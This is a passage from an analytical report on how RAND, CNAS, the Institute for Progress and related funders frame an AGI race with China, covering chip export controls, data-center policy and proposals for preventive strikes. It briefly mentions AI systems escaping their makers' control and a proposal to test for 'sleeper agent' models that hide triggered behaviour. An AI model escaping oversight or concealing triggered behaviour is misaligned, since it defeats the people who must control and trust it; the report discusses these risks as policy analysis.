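Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, favors developing AGI quickly, for reasons that have little to do with beating China. She thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when governments know something important is coming but cannot judge how far along their rivals are. The same kind of uncertainty led to the repeated crises of the early nuclear era, from Berlin to Cuba. A faster and more open path would shorten the period before AGI. Once AGI existed, governments could use it to simulate a blockade or sanctions and see how the other side might react.

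Kreps's conclusion depends on her assumption that governments and companies can observe each other's test results and computing use. She admits that a country betting on a temporary lead might prefer secrecy, and a race gives everyone more reason to hide this information. If development becomes both faster and more secret, the dangerous period will be shorter but riskier.

Brundage, who formerly advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, regards the speed as the problem. He predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. As evidence that companies were cutting corners, he noted that by 2025 they often gave outside testers only days or weeks, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held a finished model back for many months. He also noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all written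 policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors did so.

Brundage fears that governments under similar pressure could accidentally start a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate before people understand what is happening. He proposes common safety and security standards, inspections based on tracking advanced chips, and penalties for countries that refuse, ranging from withholding chips to threatening military action. He distinguishes such threats from preventive war because they would enforce known rules, but a country that had never accepted the rules would probably not see the difference.

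Brundage has the better evidence, since he can point to shorter testing times, whereas the calming effect of AGI is still a hypothesis. Kreps is still right that slowing down in secret would leave rivals guessing for longer.

#### A cartel in place of a treaty

Vaynman and Volpe, both scholars of arms control, explain why a treaty limiting AI would be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count missiles, but the same AI model may manage a supply chain or a swarm of drones. To tell which, inspectors would need so much access that they would also learn military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" for arms control.

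They suggest that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to keep military systems recognizably different from civilian ones, for example through separate hardware, watermarks or safety procedures. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid losing markets. The proposal is much less demanding than a halt to AI development, but armed forces would have to give up the advantage of hiding military uses among civilian ones. A country that expects a decisive advantage from AGI would be the least willing to do that, so the proposal works best if the race framing is wrong.

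### Incentives to fight and to cooperate

RAND researchers Michael Chase and William Marcellino applied the five problems to relations between Washington and Beijing in a paper that RAND's newsletter *Reducing AI Risks* presented in August 2025. They think the risk of conflict could rise if either country achieves AGI, but that AGI could also give both a reason to cooperate. In the passage RAND quoted, they write that "at least some degree of cooperation" would probably leave both sides better placed to avoid bad outcomes. They do not expect cooperation to happen by itself, and call for deliberate and carefully calibrated diplomacy.

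The incentives to cooperate differ by problem. Neither government gains if a terrorist learns to make a pathogen or an AI agent escapes, so cooperation on those problems resembles earlier work against nuclear proliferation. The prospect of a wonder weapon, by contrast, gives each side a reason to hide its work. Talks that begin with terrorism or loss of control are therefore more promising than talks about who may lead, though they still require each side to reveal something about its models.

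RAND's economists and strategists have also modeled the race mathematically. According to RAND, each country in the model decides whether to accelerate by weighing the perceived benefit of moving first against the perceived risk. RAND reported that the result could be a prisoner's dilemma, like the one in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's account of the racing view. Since the choice depends on what leaders perceive, evidence about loss of control might encourage cooperation more than appeals to trust would.

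### Does the research temper the race or lend it authority?

RAND's work may make the idea of an AGI race with China respectable. AI policy specialists use the term "attention hazard" for the risk that telling powerful people how important a technology is will make them rush to obtain it. When a contractor with RAND's standing tells senators that AGI might produce a decisive weapon, they may remember the claim without its conditions.

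The first press coverage supports this. The Washington Times (2025) began its story on Mitre's testimony with the warning about "wonder weapons", which of the five problems is the most direct reason for reaching AGI first. The title of the official record, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025), suggests that the senators had come to hear how to use AI. Race advocates could also draw on RAND in other ways. Dario Amodei of Anthropic took the name of his "entente" strategy, a plan for democracies to gain a lead over China, from an unpublished RAND paper.

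RAND's work can also be read as giving officials reasons to doubt the idea of a race, which Washington was already discussing. By the time Mitre testified, USCC had asked for a Manhattan Project and SCSP had promised the president dominance for a century. Mitre's testimony also made three points to senators that are not in the USCC recommendation: adoption may matter more than invention, an AGI could escape its makers' control, and the competition could cause a war.

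RAND's publications better support the second answer. Most of them weaken the premise that arriving first is decisive, and they treat loss of control as a danger to both countries. The claim about authority concerns how people used this work, and the evidence for that is thin on both sides. On one side is a single newspaper story, which shows what a reporter found interesting. On the other, there is no public record of a senator dropping the idea of a race because of Mitre. The risk would be smaller if RAND discussed adoption first, but a wonder weapon is probably what gets a busy senator to listen.

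### From problems to strategies

In 2026 RAND's researchers moved from describing the dangers to proposing what to do about them. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that for humanity to benefit from AI, people must keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI systems, and relations between rival powers must be stable enough for anyone to build the institutions that make this possible. These two conditions depend on each other. An American victory that left China frightened and well armed would not provide that stability, and an agreement between the two governments would not help much if neither could control its AI systems.

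*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, April 2026) rejects an all-out race but doesn't call for anyone to slow down. It draws on the Cold War, when both superpowers became safer by making sure their forces could survive a first strike. Under this strategy, the United States would make its AI industry hard to cripple and develop ways to counter an opponent's new AI-enabled weapons. If it could ride out a rival's breakthrough, it would have less reason to panic, and the rival would have less to gain from attacking.

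This is a direct alternative to the USCC's request, because it tries to ensure that the United States could survive coming second. It would help even if forecasts of AGI turn out to be wrong, since a resilient power grid is useful anyway. A defense against a weapon that nobody has invented is harder to prepare, because American officials would have to guess which AI capability to defend against and might have only months to adapt. Nuclear planners knew roughly what a missile could do when they built hardened silos.

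Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, published by RAND, makes a related proposal to rely on mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. He and other RAND authors had already criticized a plan to deter rival projects by threatening sabotage. Mazarr asks more of Beijing than Frelinger and Mueller do, because restraint has to be mutual, while a country can build resilience alone.

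By then, some of RAND's work no longer described a race with a single finish line. Mitre and Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, had described five separate AI races with China in a Foreign Affairs article in July 2025. A year later, Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, treated AGI as only one of five contests and argued that resilience and risk management belong at the center of a competitive strategy. Because this argument is still framed in terms of competition, it may persuade officials who would ignore a plea for restraint. The companies, which own most of the data centers, may be harder to persuade. Mueller had warned in 2025 that they could resist paying for resilience if they were not convinced they needed it, and a company that believes it is in a race has a strong reason to spend the money on more chips instead.

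## The Center for a New American Security

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank that works on defense and foreign policy. In August 2026 it published a report on AGI. Its author, like several people at RAND, doubts that the United States or China would automatically dominate the other by building AGI first. He also wants the United States to stop its technology from helping China, and to study when it might have to intervene against a Chinese AGI project. A year earlier, another CNAS author had called for "decisive technical superiority" over China.

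### People and money

CNAS has better contacts among defense officials of both parties than most think tanks. Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded it in 2007, and both took senior posts in the Obama administration two years later. Its chief executive, Richard Fontaine, advised the Republican senator John McCain. Robert Work, the vice chair of NSCAI, once ran CNAS and is still one of its experts.

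CNAS publishes a list of its donors, which has included weapons makers such as Northrop Grumman, technology companies such as Microsoft, allied governments, and Open Philanthropy. Weapons makers profit from military competition, while Open Philanthropy worries about AI catastrophes, so the donors do not all have the same interest in a race.

Most of CNAS's AI work comes from its Technology and National Security Program, which Vivek Chilukuri directs. The program's staff talk to AI safety researchers as well as soldiers and diplomats. CNAS thanked several outside readers for comments on a report about global computing power, including Lennart Heim, a compute specialist, and Romeo Dean, a co-author of "AI 2027", a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Jacob Helberg, who said as a USCC commissioner that China was racing towards AGI, was an adjunct fellow of the program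 when Martina and Tong (2024) quoted him in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*.

### "Superpowers and AGI"

Jacob Stokes wrote CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which came out on August 27. He is a China specialist who worked on Joe Biden's national security staff when Biden was vice president. He was also a senior analyst on China at the U.S. Institute of Peace, according to USCC's *Jacob Stokes Bio* (2024).

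Stokes assumes a world in which AGI is imminent or already exists, and calls his method "informed speculation". He doesn't predict when AGI will arrive, or whether it will. He defines it fairly loosely, as systems that reach human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks. He finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the "North Star" it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. This roughly matches the other evidence on Chinese plans.

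His main claim is that AGI would not by itself give a state geopolitical dominance. The state would have to use it to gain wealth, power and influence, and this could fail if the AGI can't do the particular task that matters or does it at a higher cost than the alternatives. Suppose an AGI can find tanks in a satellite photograph for a dollar, and an older, specialized program finds them just as well for a cent. The AGI would be a great scientific achievement, but it wouldn't help the army find more tanks.

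#### Five ways to gain or lose power

CNAS lists five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China.

*Economic growth and productive capacity.* If AGI can do the work of engineers and programmers, a country can produce more with the same population and can later afford a larger military. But output rises only as firms reorganize their work, and better planning doesn't get a factory the steel or electricity it is waiting for any sooner.

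*Influence over the global information environment.* People in many countries may come to rely on American or Chinese AI for news, schooling and advice, which would give the companies that make it some control over what people learn. The companies would have less control if users could easily switch systems or alter an open model. Stokes wants Washington to limit the reach of authoritarian digital infrastructure and to offer alternatives that suit democracies and leave other countries free to choose.

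New military capabilities are the mechanism closest to the "wonder weapon" in Mitre's Senate testimony. Stokes's examples include offensive cyber tools. Armed forces would still have to buy, test and learn to use most other new weapons. According to an earlier CNAS report on military AI, which the South China Morning Post quoted, most changes in the near and middle term would be "incremental and narrow", though some later ones could be revolutionary.

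*Large-scale misalignment or loss of control.* AI systems that escape a state's control could damage its economy and armed forces, and perhaps its rival's too. Stokes counts this danger as part of the balance of power, while other authors usually treat it as a matter for safety policy. In Stokes's account, a country could therefore weaken its own position by building AGI first.

AGI could put many people out of work and turn them against their government, or leave allies resentful and dependent. A country could therefore become richer but politically weaker. Stokes recommends programs to soften the effects on society, at home and abroad.

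He writes that all five could work in complicated ways, and looks for the limits of each to "inject some realism into a debate that often veers into the fantastical". His framework lists things to check but doesn't measure how large any of the effects would be.

#### A six-month lead

An example with invented numbers illustrates the framework. Suppose the United States builds AGI six months before China, but Chinese firms adopt it faster. Each month, another 1% of American firms learn to use it well. Chinese firms start six months later, but another 1.5% of them learn each month. After 18 months the shares are equal, at 18%. After three years China leads by 45% to 36%. If Chinese firms also adopted AGI at 1% a month, the United States would keep a lead of six percentage points until nearly every firm was using it.

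| Mechanism | The six-month American lead | Faster Chinese adoption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth | American firms gain first | China passes them after 18 months |
| Information | American products sign up foreign users first, and some will stay | Chinese products improve through use and may win others over |
| Military | A cyber weapon could be ready before China has an answer | China gets more from uses that need training and new equipment |
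| Loss of control | The United States meets the danger first, with nobody's mistakes to learn from | A failure does more damage because more systems are in use |
| Politics | Little effect while few firms use AGI | Chinese workers lose their jobs sooner |

In this example, the main reason to fear being six months behind is military. If the United States could use those months to disable China's computing or its nuclear forces, China would never get the chance to adopt anything. A similar problem arises if the American AGI speeds up AI research so much that the gap keeps growing, as Aschenbrenner expected. Stokes's framework doesn't refute either possibility, but it shows how much the case for racing depends on them, since a lead that is merely useful can disappear within two years.

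### The proposal that made the headlines

Stokes examines the choices facing the two governments in four phases: both are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, only one has it, and both have it. He warns that the phases may be hard to tell apart, because AGI might arrive gradually or out of sight. His recommendations include discussing AGI with allies and with China through diplomatic channels, and developing a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems.

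He also wants the government to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. One option he considers is sabotaging the leading country's systems through infiltration or cyberattack. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him as saying that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The final option is missiles and bombs, which he describes as the most dangerous and the most likely to escalate. The possibilities include a preventive strike before China has AGI. Such a strike goes further than SCSP's 2025 memo, which proposed attack options only against systems that an adversary had turned into weapons.

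Preventive strikes fit badly with the rest of the report. If a country with AGI still has to adopt it, pay for it and keep it under control, its rival has time to respond, and risking war between nuclear powers to avoid second place would be extreme. A strike makes sense only if Chinese AGI would be close to decisive. Stokes could reply that he has left this possibility open and that governments should plan for unlikely disasters. That is a fair defense of holding an exercise, which might well convince its players that a strike is a terrible idea. But an exercise can't settle when to strike. A president would have to decide that China was close to AGI, and Stokes himself says that moment might not be observable.

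Another of his recommendations fits better. If China gets AGI first, he wants the United States to be ready to reverse engineer or steal it, which assumes that the country in second place can recover. He thinks China's record of stealing American technology would justify this. He concedes that for decades American intelligence agencies have not been organized to steal technological secrets.

The press focused on the bombing. TechRadar reported that Stokes thought AGI was inevitable, although he declines to judge whether it will emerge. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called striking data centers over their possible future use "the height of recklessness". In China, the state-run Global Times compared such talk to terrorism in *Military strikes on China's data centers* and warned that former CNAS staff could bring the ideas into official policy. It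 also took Stokes's remark about working "backwards from the science to the policy implications" as an admission that he had wanted to influence policy from the start. But he was comparing AGI with nuclear weapons, which policymakers had to understand before they could decide what to do about them.

Many readers, including Chinese ones, therefore saw the report as a threat, although it mostly tempers the race framing. Much the same happened to Mitre's testimony when a newspaper led with wonder weapons. Stokes has less reason to complain than Mitre, because he himself proposed studying the strikes.

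### "Promethean Rivalry" and "Catalyzing Crisis"

Sixteen months earlier, Bill Drexel had come much closer to the race framing in CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025). He compares AI with nuclear weapons and space flight, and looks at four areas in which the competition could change human life: the norms of war, the power of the state, genetic engineering, and catastrophic risks. He rates the chance of cooperation between Washington and Beijing as negligible on state power, low on war and genetic engineering, and "medium-low" on catastrophic risks.

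He concludes from this that the United States should extend its lead as far as possible. If the two countries were nearly equal and China refused to cooperate, he expects each would lower its standards to keep up with the other. He acknowledges that AI safety advocates fear a race, but thinks one has already begun and no better option is feasible.

Close rivals may well cut corners, but the argument overlooks that a country trying to catch up is also tempted to, and Drexel himself thinks China's safety culture is poor. A larger American lead would make Chinese laboratories less important without making them more careful. The history he cites also gives reasons to doubt the argument, since he notes that America's decisive nuclear advantage over the Soviet Union was very short-lived and that the promised economic boost from nuclear energy turned out to be marginal.

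The race Drexel describes is broader than a race to AGI. He regards superintelligence as theoretical, and is more concerned with whether other countries copy China's use of AI for surveillance and censorship. His one numerical recommendation is a fund, shared with partner countries, to pay for technology that supports democracy. It would be equal to 15% of what China spends each year on buying technology for authoritarian control.

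Drexel also advised American officials to talk less about AI risks abroad, because developing countries suspect that safety rules will hold them back and China encourages that suspicion. The advice is surprising because a year earlier he and Caleb Withers had written "Catalyzing Crisis" (2024), a primer on those risks that told national-security officials to take AI catastrophes seriously. The paper traced the danger to four sources: new capabilities, the technical difficulty of making AI safe, its use inside complex systems, and the conditions in which companies develop it. Those conditions include competition, which can lead developers to skip tests.

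The two papers are compatible in principle. A government can prepare for catastrophes at home and present a hopeful picture abroad, and in 2025 Drexel still wanted quiet diplomacy on AI safety. But in practice, an all-out effort to extend the lead would increase the pressure that he and Withers had warned about.

### Keeping chips from China

CNAS authors agree much more about chips. Their papers have dealt with which chips to sell, how to stop smuggling, and whether the chips themselves could help enforce the rules.

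In "Secure, Governable Chips" (2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Withers proposed putting a small security module on advanced AI chips. The module would check that a chip was running approved software and, where the rules required it, had a current license. If the license lapsed, the chip would stop working. Washington could then sell chips for harmless uses and keep some control over them afterwards. The authors noted that many phones and data-center chips already have similar features. The hard part is making a module that a government with a laboratory and plenty of time cannot break. Foreign customers may also avoid a chip that Washington can switch off.

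Erich Grunewald and Fist estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smuggling is concealed. xAI's Colossus, one of the largest training clusters of 2024, opened with 100,000 chips, though chips scattered among many buyers are less useful for training than the same number in one building. Grunewald and Fist recommended more money for the office that enforces export controls, rewards for informers, and a way to verify where chips are.

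CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) collects more recent work in the same direction. Janet Egan and James Sanders argue that allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China threatens a key American advantage. Egan and Michelle Nie want tighter limits on chipmaking tools because these would affect what China can produce for years, whereas chip restrictions affect what it can acquire today. Daniel Remler and Ben Hayum study "adversarial distillation", in which Chinese developers gain unauthorized access to American models and use them to improve their own.

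#### Denial without a finish line

A person can support these controls without believing that AGI will be decisive. Companies need chips to run models as well as to train them. If power comes from using AI widely, as Stokes argues, a shortage of chips limits how many Chinese factories, laboratories and military units can use good models at once, whether or not anyone builds AGI. His recommendation that American resources and technology should not aid China's AI development is therefore consistent with his framework.

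One weakness of this version of the argument is that factories can often make do with small open models, as the USCC's staff observed, so controls on the best chips may do little to slow their adoption of AI. The controls should matter more for AI agents that work for hours at a time and use a lot of compute. Another weakness is that if the contest lasts for decades, China has time to build its own chip industry, and American controls give it more reason to do so. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 can ignore this problem, but Stokes has to account for it because the plan is for "years and decades".

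### Does CNAS speak with one voice?

CNAS does not take institutional positions, and its authors disagree about what the competition is. Drexel wants decisive superiority and expects little from talks. Stokes doubts that AGI brings automatic dominance, and he and Remler have urged Trump to discuss military AI with Xi. In a December commentary in The Dispatch (2025), a CNAS author called for humility because nobody knows whether AGI is possible. Drexel had left by the time CNAS held an event on his report, a week after its publication, so part of the change in tone may reflect who was on staff.

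In *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) argues that what a Chinese model can do matters more than how far it trails an American one. An open model that could help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if American models are a year ahead. He therefore proposes measuring the absolute risks of Chinese models and responding to those. This weakens the race framing, which depends on comparing the two countries' models, without making China look less threatening.

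CNAS authors come closest to agreeing that the United States should sell less to China and guard its technology better. An official could take that advice without learning that they disagree about whether the race has a finish line. Fist, who worked on both chip papers, also joined the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, which supports both chip controls and proposals to build American data centers faster.

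## The Institute for Progress

The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants AI companies to protect their models better in return for government help with building data centers. It has also calculated how chip sales to China would affect the American lead in computing. Its founders first set out to speed up science, technology and construction, an aim that appeals to both parties, and the focus on China came later.

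Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney launched the Institute for Progress in January 2022. *Progress is a policy choice* (Stapp and Watney 2022) gives its mission as speeding up progress "while safeguarding humanity's future". Its staff work on science funding, skilled immigration, biotechnology, infrastructure and emerging technology. Faster permits help both a Republican who wants a gas plant and a Democrat who wants a geothermal one. Watney also knew people on both sides, having worked at the Progressive Policy Institute, which is close to centrist Democrats, and at two free-market organizations, the R Street Institute and the Mercatus Center (FAS, *Caleb Watney*).

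IFP names the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Arnold Ventures, Open Philanthropy and the Smith Richardson Foundation among its funders, and says it takes no money from corporations or foreign governments. The ban on corporate money matters because IFP writes about rules worth billions of dollars to Nvidia and the cloud companies. EA Forum's *Institute for Progress* (2022) lists Open Philanthropy, with $1.6 million, and the Future Fund, with $480,000, among its early donors. Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe, also gave money, as did Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed later in 2022. Most of IFP's grants are not tied to a project, so readers usually can't match a donor to a paper.

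### Special Compute Zones

IFP's main early work on AI was a series that began with *Compute in America* (2024). Its premise was that AI improves mostly through methods that use more computation. If so, a country that can't power large data centers will eventually lose the best models to one that can.

The series ended in February 2025 with IFP's *Special Compute Zones*. OpenAI had reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 30 megawatts. Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly planning a single supercomputer for as early as 2028 that would need up to 5 gigawatts, about 167 times as much. But a new American transmission line takes ten years on average, and the largest maker of gas turbines had reportedly sold out beyond 2030.

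The companies could easily afford the electricity. IFP put the capital cost of running one Nvidia H100 chip at about $11,250 a year and its power at about $550, so leaving the chip idle for three weeks costs more than powering it for a year. Saving time is therefore the most valuable help the government can offer an AI company, and IFP proposed that the government ask for something in return.

IFP argued that companies were protecting their models too poorly to stop a capable foreign intelligence service because they were "locked in a race with each other" and any company that slowed down to fix this would fall behind. In the zones, IFP wanted the government to speed up permits, help finance power plants and put data-center orders for turbines and transformers ahead of others. The government would prioritize those orders under the Defense Production Act, the law behind the DX rating that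 the USCC commissioners requested. In return, companies would have to defend their sites, staff and supply chains against the most sophisticated attackers. Intelligence agencies would help screen employees and test the defenses. IFP listed existing federal standards as a starting point but admitted that they were not enough.

Much of the proposal's speed would come from national-security exemptions, which IFP treats mainly as an advantage. The government might lend without regard to other laws, override state zoning rules, and keep environmental reviews secret so that opponents could not easily sue. The drawback is that people living next to a new gas plant would lose much of their say, on the grounds that America is competing with China.

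Officials adopted IFP's ideas for building faster more readily than its security conditions. In January 2025 the Biden administration opened federal land to AI data centers and attached some security requirements. IFP thought these were too weak, and it also objected to Biden's insistence on clean power and his lack of a full plan for permits. It preferred the energy policy in Trump's orders that July. Projects needed at least $500 million in private capital, as CSIS's *Experts React* noted, and builders would get faster permits. But Trump also revoked Biden's order, including its security requirements, without adding anything comparable. Companies that already have their permits have little reason to accept security requirements later.

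### The Launch Sequence

In August 2025 IFP published "The Launch Sequence", a set of essays, mostly by outside experts, on AI projects that companies have little commercial reason to pursue. Its introduction, *Preparing for Launch*, draws on "differential technology development", the idea that society should speed up protective technologies so that they arrive before dangerous ones. It predicts that dangerous AI capabilities will spread quickly and argues that too few people are using AI to build things that favor defense over offense.

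IFP's *Emerging Technology* lists fifteen essays besides the introduction. About half are mainly about faster science, such as laboratories that test new materials automatically. Most of the others are about security:

- "The Great Refactor" would use AI to repair widely used open-source code, removing memory errors that hackers exploit.
- "Operation Patchlight" would give the defenders of computer networks better AI than their attackers have.
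- "A Sprint Toward Security Level 5" takes its name from the top of a RAND scale and aims to protect American AI from the most capable states.
- "Preventing AI Sleeper Agents" would have the Pentagon lead tests for models that behave well until something triggers hidden behavior.

Repairing code, like RAND's "rideout" strategy, would help the United States even if another country had the best model. Only two of the fifteen proposals deal directly with whether people can control AI systems: the one on sleeper agents and one on mapping a mammal's brain to learn how to make AI safer. In January 2026 IFP asked for more proposals to prepare the world for advanced AI.

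### Counting chips

IFP's papers on chip sales got more attention. In October 2025 the Trump administration was considering whether to let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a planned chip with half the performance of its best one, the B300, at about half the price. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) pointed out that a buyer could order twice as many. IFP estimated that a training cluster of B30As would cost about 20% more than an equally powerful one of B300s, a difference Beijing could easily subsidize.

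To see how sales would affect the American lead, IFP converted all AI chips into "B300-equivalents" by processing power. It assumed that the world's stock of Nvidia chips would grow 2.3-fold during 2026, from 3.34 million B300-equivalents to 7.68 million, which means Nvidia would produce 4.34 million. Nvidia uses 63% of the specialized packaging capacity that nearly all American AI chips need, so IFP divided Nvidia's production by 0.63 to get 6.89 million for all American chip designers. It estimated that Chinese designers would produce 167,000.

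With no sales and no smuggling, American buyers would get three quarters of the 6.89 million, or about 5.17 million, and buyers in partner countries would get the rest. China would have its own 167,000, giving American buyers a lead of 31 to 1.

If Washington allows the B30A and China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned production, matching its share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls, China gains 1.13 million B300-equivalents, for a total of about 1.3 million. If Nvidia can make extra chips for China, Americans still get 5.17 million and the American lead falls to 4 to 1. If factories are already full, China's chips come out of everyone else's supply and the lead falls to 3.3 to 1.

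| Scenario for 2026 | American lead if factories can make extra chips | American lead if they can't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No sales, no smuggling | 31 to 1 | 31 to 1 |
| No legal sales, but China smuggles in 4% of American chips | 11.7 to 1 | 11.2 to 1 |
| Nvidia sells China 26% of its planned output | 4.0 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| Nvidia sells China 45% of its planned output | 2.4 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| All American chip designers sell on a large scale | 1.6 to 1 | China leads, 1.1 to 1 |

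The figure of 31 is very sensitive to error because China's own production is so small. If Chinese factories made twice as much as IFP expects, the lead without sales would drop to about 15 to 1, while the lead with moderate sales would only drop from 4 to 3.5. Smuggling alone would cut the 31 by well over half. So the low figures in the table are more reliable than the high one, and the fall from 31 to 4 looks more dramatic than it should.

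The ratios also cover only chips made in 2026. Among chips already installed, IFP put the American lead in AI supercomputing at about five to one, and AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* put the lead in all AI computing at roughly ten to one.

IFP also doesn't say how much of a lead in model quality a given ratio would provide. Chinese models have stayed fairly close to American ones despite China's shortage of chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticizes export controls for relying on an outdated, hardware-centered view of AI. That criticism is somewhat overstated, since Chinese executives complain about the shortage, and chips also limit how many people can use a model.

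### Would sales keep China dependent?

Nvidia and David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, argued that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American technology. Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips also write their software for them, which makes it expensive to switch. A ban sends those developers to Huawei, which can use their money and experience to improve its chips and later sell them around the world. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) likewise argued that a ban on the H200, an older Nvidia chip, had been doing "exactly what China wanted".

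IFP answered that Huawei's sales were limited by how many chips it could make, not by demand. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, Nvidia's sales to China don't reduce Huawei's and only add to China's total supply. IFP cited estimates that only 5% to 20% of Huawei's AI chips were usable, compared with 60% to 80% of Nvidia's latest. Every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found processors made in Taiwan, so it wasn't certain that China could produce them in volume. IFP also expected Beijing to guarantee Huawei some buyers whatever Washington did.

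Other estimates of Huawei's output are fairly close to IFP's. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* deliberately assumed very high production and still found that Huawei would make only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. IFP's highest estimate works out to slightly less.

IFP is therefore probably right about the next year or two. The argument about dependence is longer-term, and software matters more to it. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025), IFP's paper on the H200, concedes that a complete ban might lead Beijing to give Huawei's chips to its best developers, who would improve the software. It replies that Beijing had already made DeepSeek work with Huawei, which led to a failed training run, and that good software is little use without enough chips to run it on. This reply holds only as long as China can't get the tools to make more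 chips. IFP wants to stop all exports to China of the lithography machines needed to make advanced AI chips, which would require the Dutch government to agree.

Beijing's conduct is a problem for Sacks's argument about dependence. In 2025 Chinese regulators told companies not to buy the H20, a weaker chip that Washington was willing to let Nvidia sell. A government that turns down chips to avoid dependence will probably keep trying to become self-sufficient while it buys better ones.

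Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argues that the critics' fears depend on superintelligence being close, and that progress had reached a plateau. The models released since then make the plateau claim hard to defend. The first claim is stronger, but IFP's case doesn't rest entirely on superintelligence being close. IFP also wants American companies to have the computing power to serve more customers, which is an ordinary commercial advantage.

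### What officials did with the numbers

Soon after the Blackwell paper came out, a wire story by Karen Freifeld reported its best and worst cases. The following month Trump refused to sell Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B30A. IFP wanted this, but there is no public evidence that the paper influenced him or his advisers.

IFP lost the next argument, which was over the H200. Khan and colleagues published their paper on December 7, and a day later came the news that the administration would allow sales of the chip. They estimated that a training cluster of H200s would cost about 50% more than a comparable one of Nvidia's latest chips, a bigger difference than for the B30A but still affordable with subsidies. With no sales or smuggling, they expected an American lead of between 21 and 49 to 1, depending on how much American companies used a faster, less precise kind of arithmetic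 that only the newer chips support. Unlimited sales would cut the lead to between 1.2 and 6.7 to 1 according to the paper's summary, though its main text puts the low end at 1.3.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that the number of chips sold mattered more than the decision to sell. According to CNAS, the rule that followed in January 2026 capped shipments of each chip at half of what American buyers had already bought. The H200 also faced a 25% tariff. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could allow up to one million chips.

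A million H200s equal only about 264,000 B300s by the conversion rate in IFP's October paper. If China bought them all and smuggled no chips, the United States would still lead by about 12 to 1 in chips made in 2026, counting China's own production. That is far below 31 to 1, but roughly what IFP expected from smuggling alone. If China also smuggled chips, the lead would be about 7 to 1. The March paper examined whether making H200s for China would take chips away from American customers, a concern members of Congress can share without having any opinion about AGI.

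IFP's clearest success has been supplying numbers. In June 2026 David Feith, a former Trump administration official, used its production estimates in testimony published in *AI and the American Dream*. He cited the 6.89 million figure and the estimate that Huawei would make only 1% to 2% as much computing capacity as the United States.

IFP also favors selling American AI abroad, except to China. In March 2026 IFP's *America's AI Exports Program* advised the government to offer other countries a wide range of packages, including American-run cloud services. For governments worried about depending on foreigners, it suggested putting the data centers in those countries and helping the governments test the models themselves. Sacks had much the same aim but would also sell to China.

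### Spending the lead

Together, IFP's proposals would have the United States build faster at home, withhold chips from China, and then use part of the resulting lead to work on security and safety. So far there is little sign of that last step. Trump dropped the security conditions that Biden had attached, and many of the Launch Sequence projects need public money or a federal agency to run them.

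Both chip papers list the benefits of a lead in computing as more powerful models, more AI companies and wider use of AI. Neither list includes time for testing or the option of a pause. Khan and colleagues add that the lead could help the United States use AI to speed up AI research, which would mean using the lead to develop AI even faster.

IFP's own account of the industry explains why a lead over China might never make American companies more cautious. If they are racing each other, they will still be doing so when China is far behind. OpenAI can't use a national lead to slow down if Google won't slow down too. Avi Parrack, in a paper summarized in Forethought's *Our research*, argues that the United States could probably slow frontier research for safety and still compete with China. That makes a pause possible for the country, but the companies would still need a rule or agreement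 that covered all of them. IFP designed something of that kind for security, but for the problem of controlling advanced systems, the Launch Sequence offers research.

Whether this counts as racing depends on the definition. In these papers IFP doesn't claim that Beijing is trying to reach AGI first or that second place means subjugation. A ratio has no finish line, and a lead of 4 to 1 settles nothing permanently. IFP's premises are therefore much milder than those of SCSP or the USCC commissioners, but its advice is harder to tell apart from theirs. It wants the "largest possible advantage" in computing and a halt to the growth of China's AI chipmaking, and a Chinese official who read that would have little reason to care whether IFP believed in a finish line. The work on defense might reassure him a little, because Chinese companies run much of the same open-source code and would also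 be safer if Americans repaired it.

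## Policy fellowships and grants paid for by AI safety funders

In 2022, Open Philanthropy, which also funded CNAS, RAND and IFP, paid to start the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The institute trains specialists in AI and biotechnology and pays their salaries while they work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics say fellows in government have promoted fears that AI could wipe out humanity and efforts to keep advanced chips from China. Published profiles show that at least two fellows worked on chip controls. The public case that fellows promoted concern about extinction rests mostly on who paid them.

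### How a placement fellowship works

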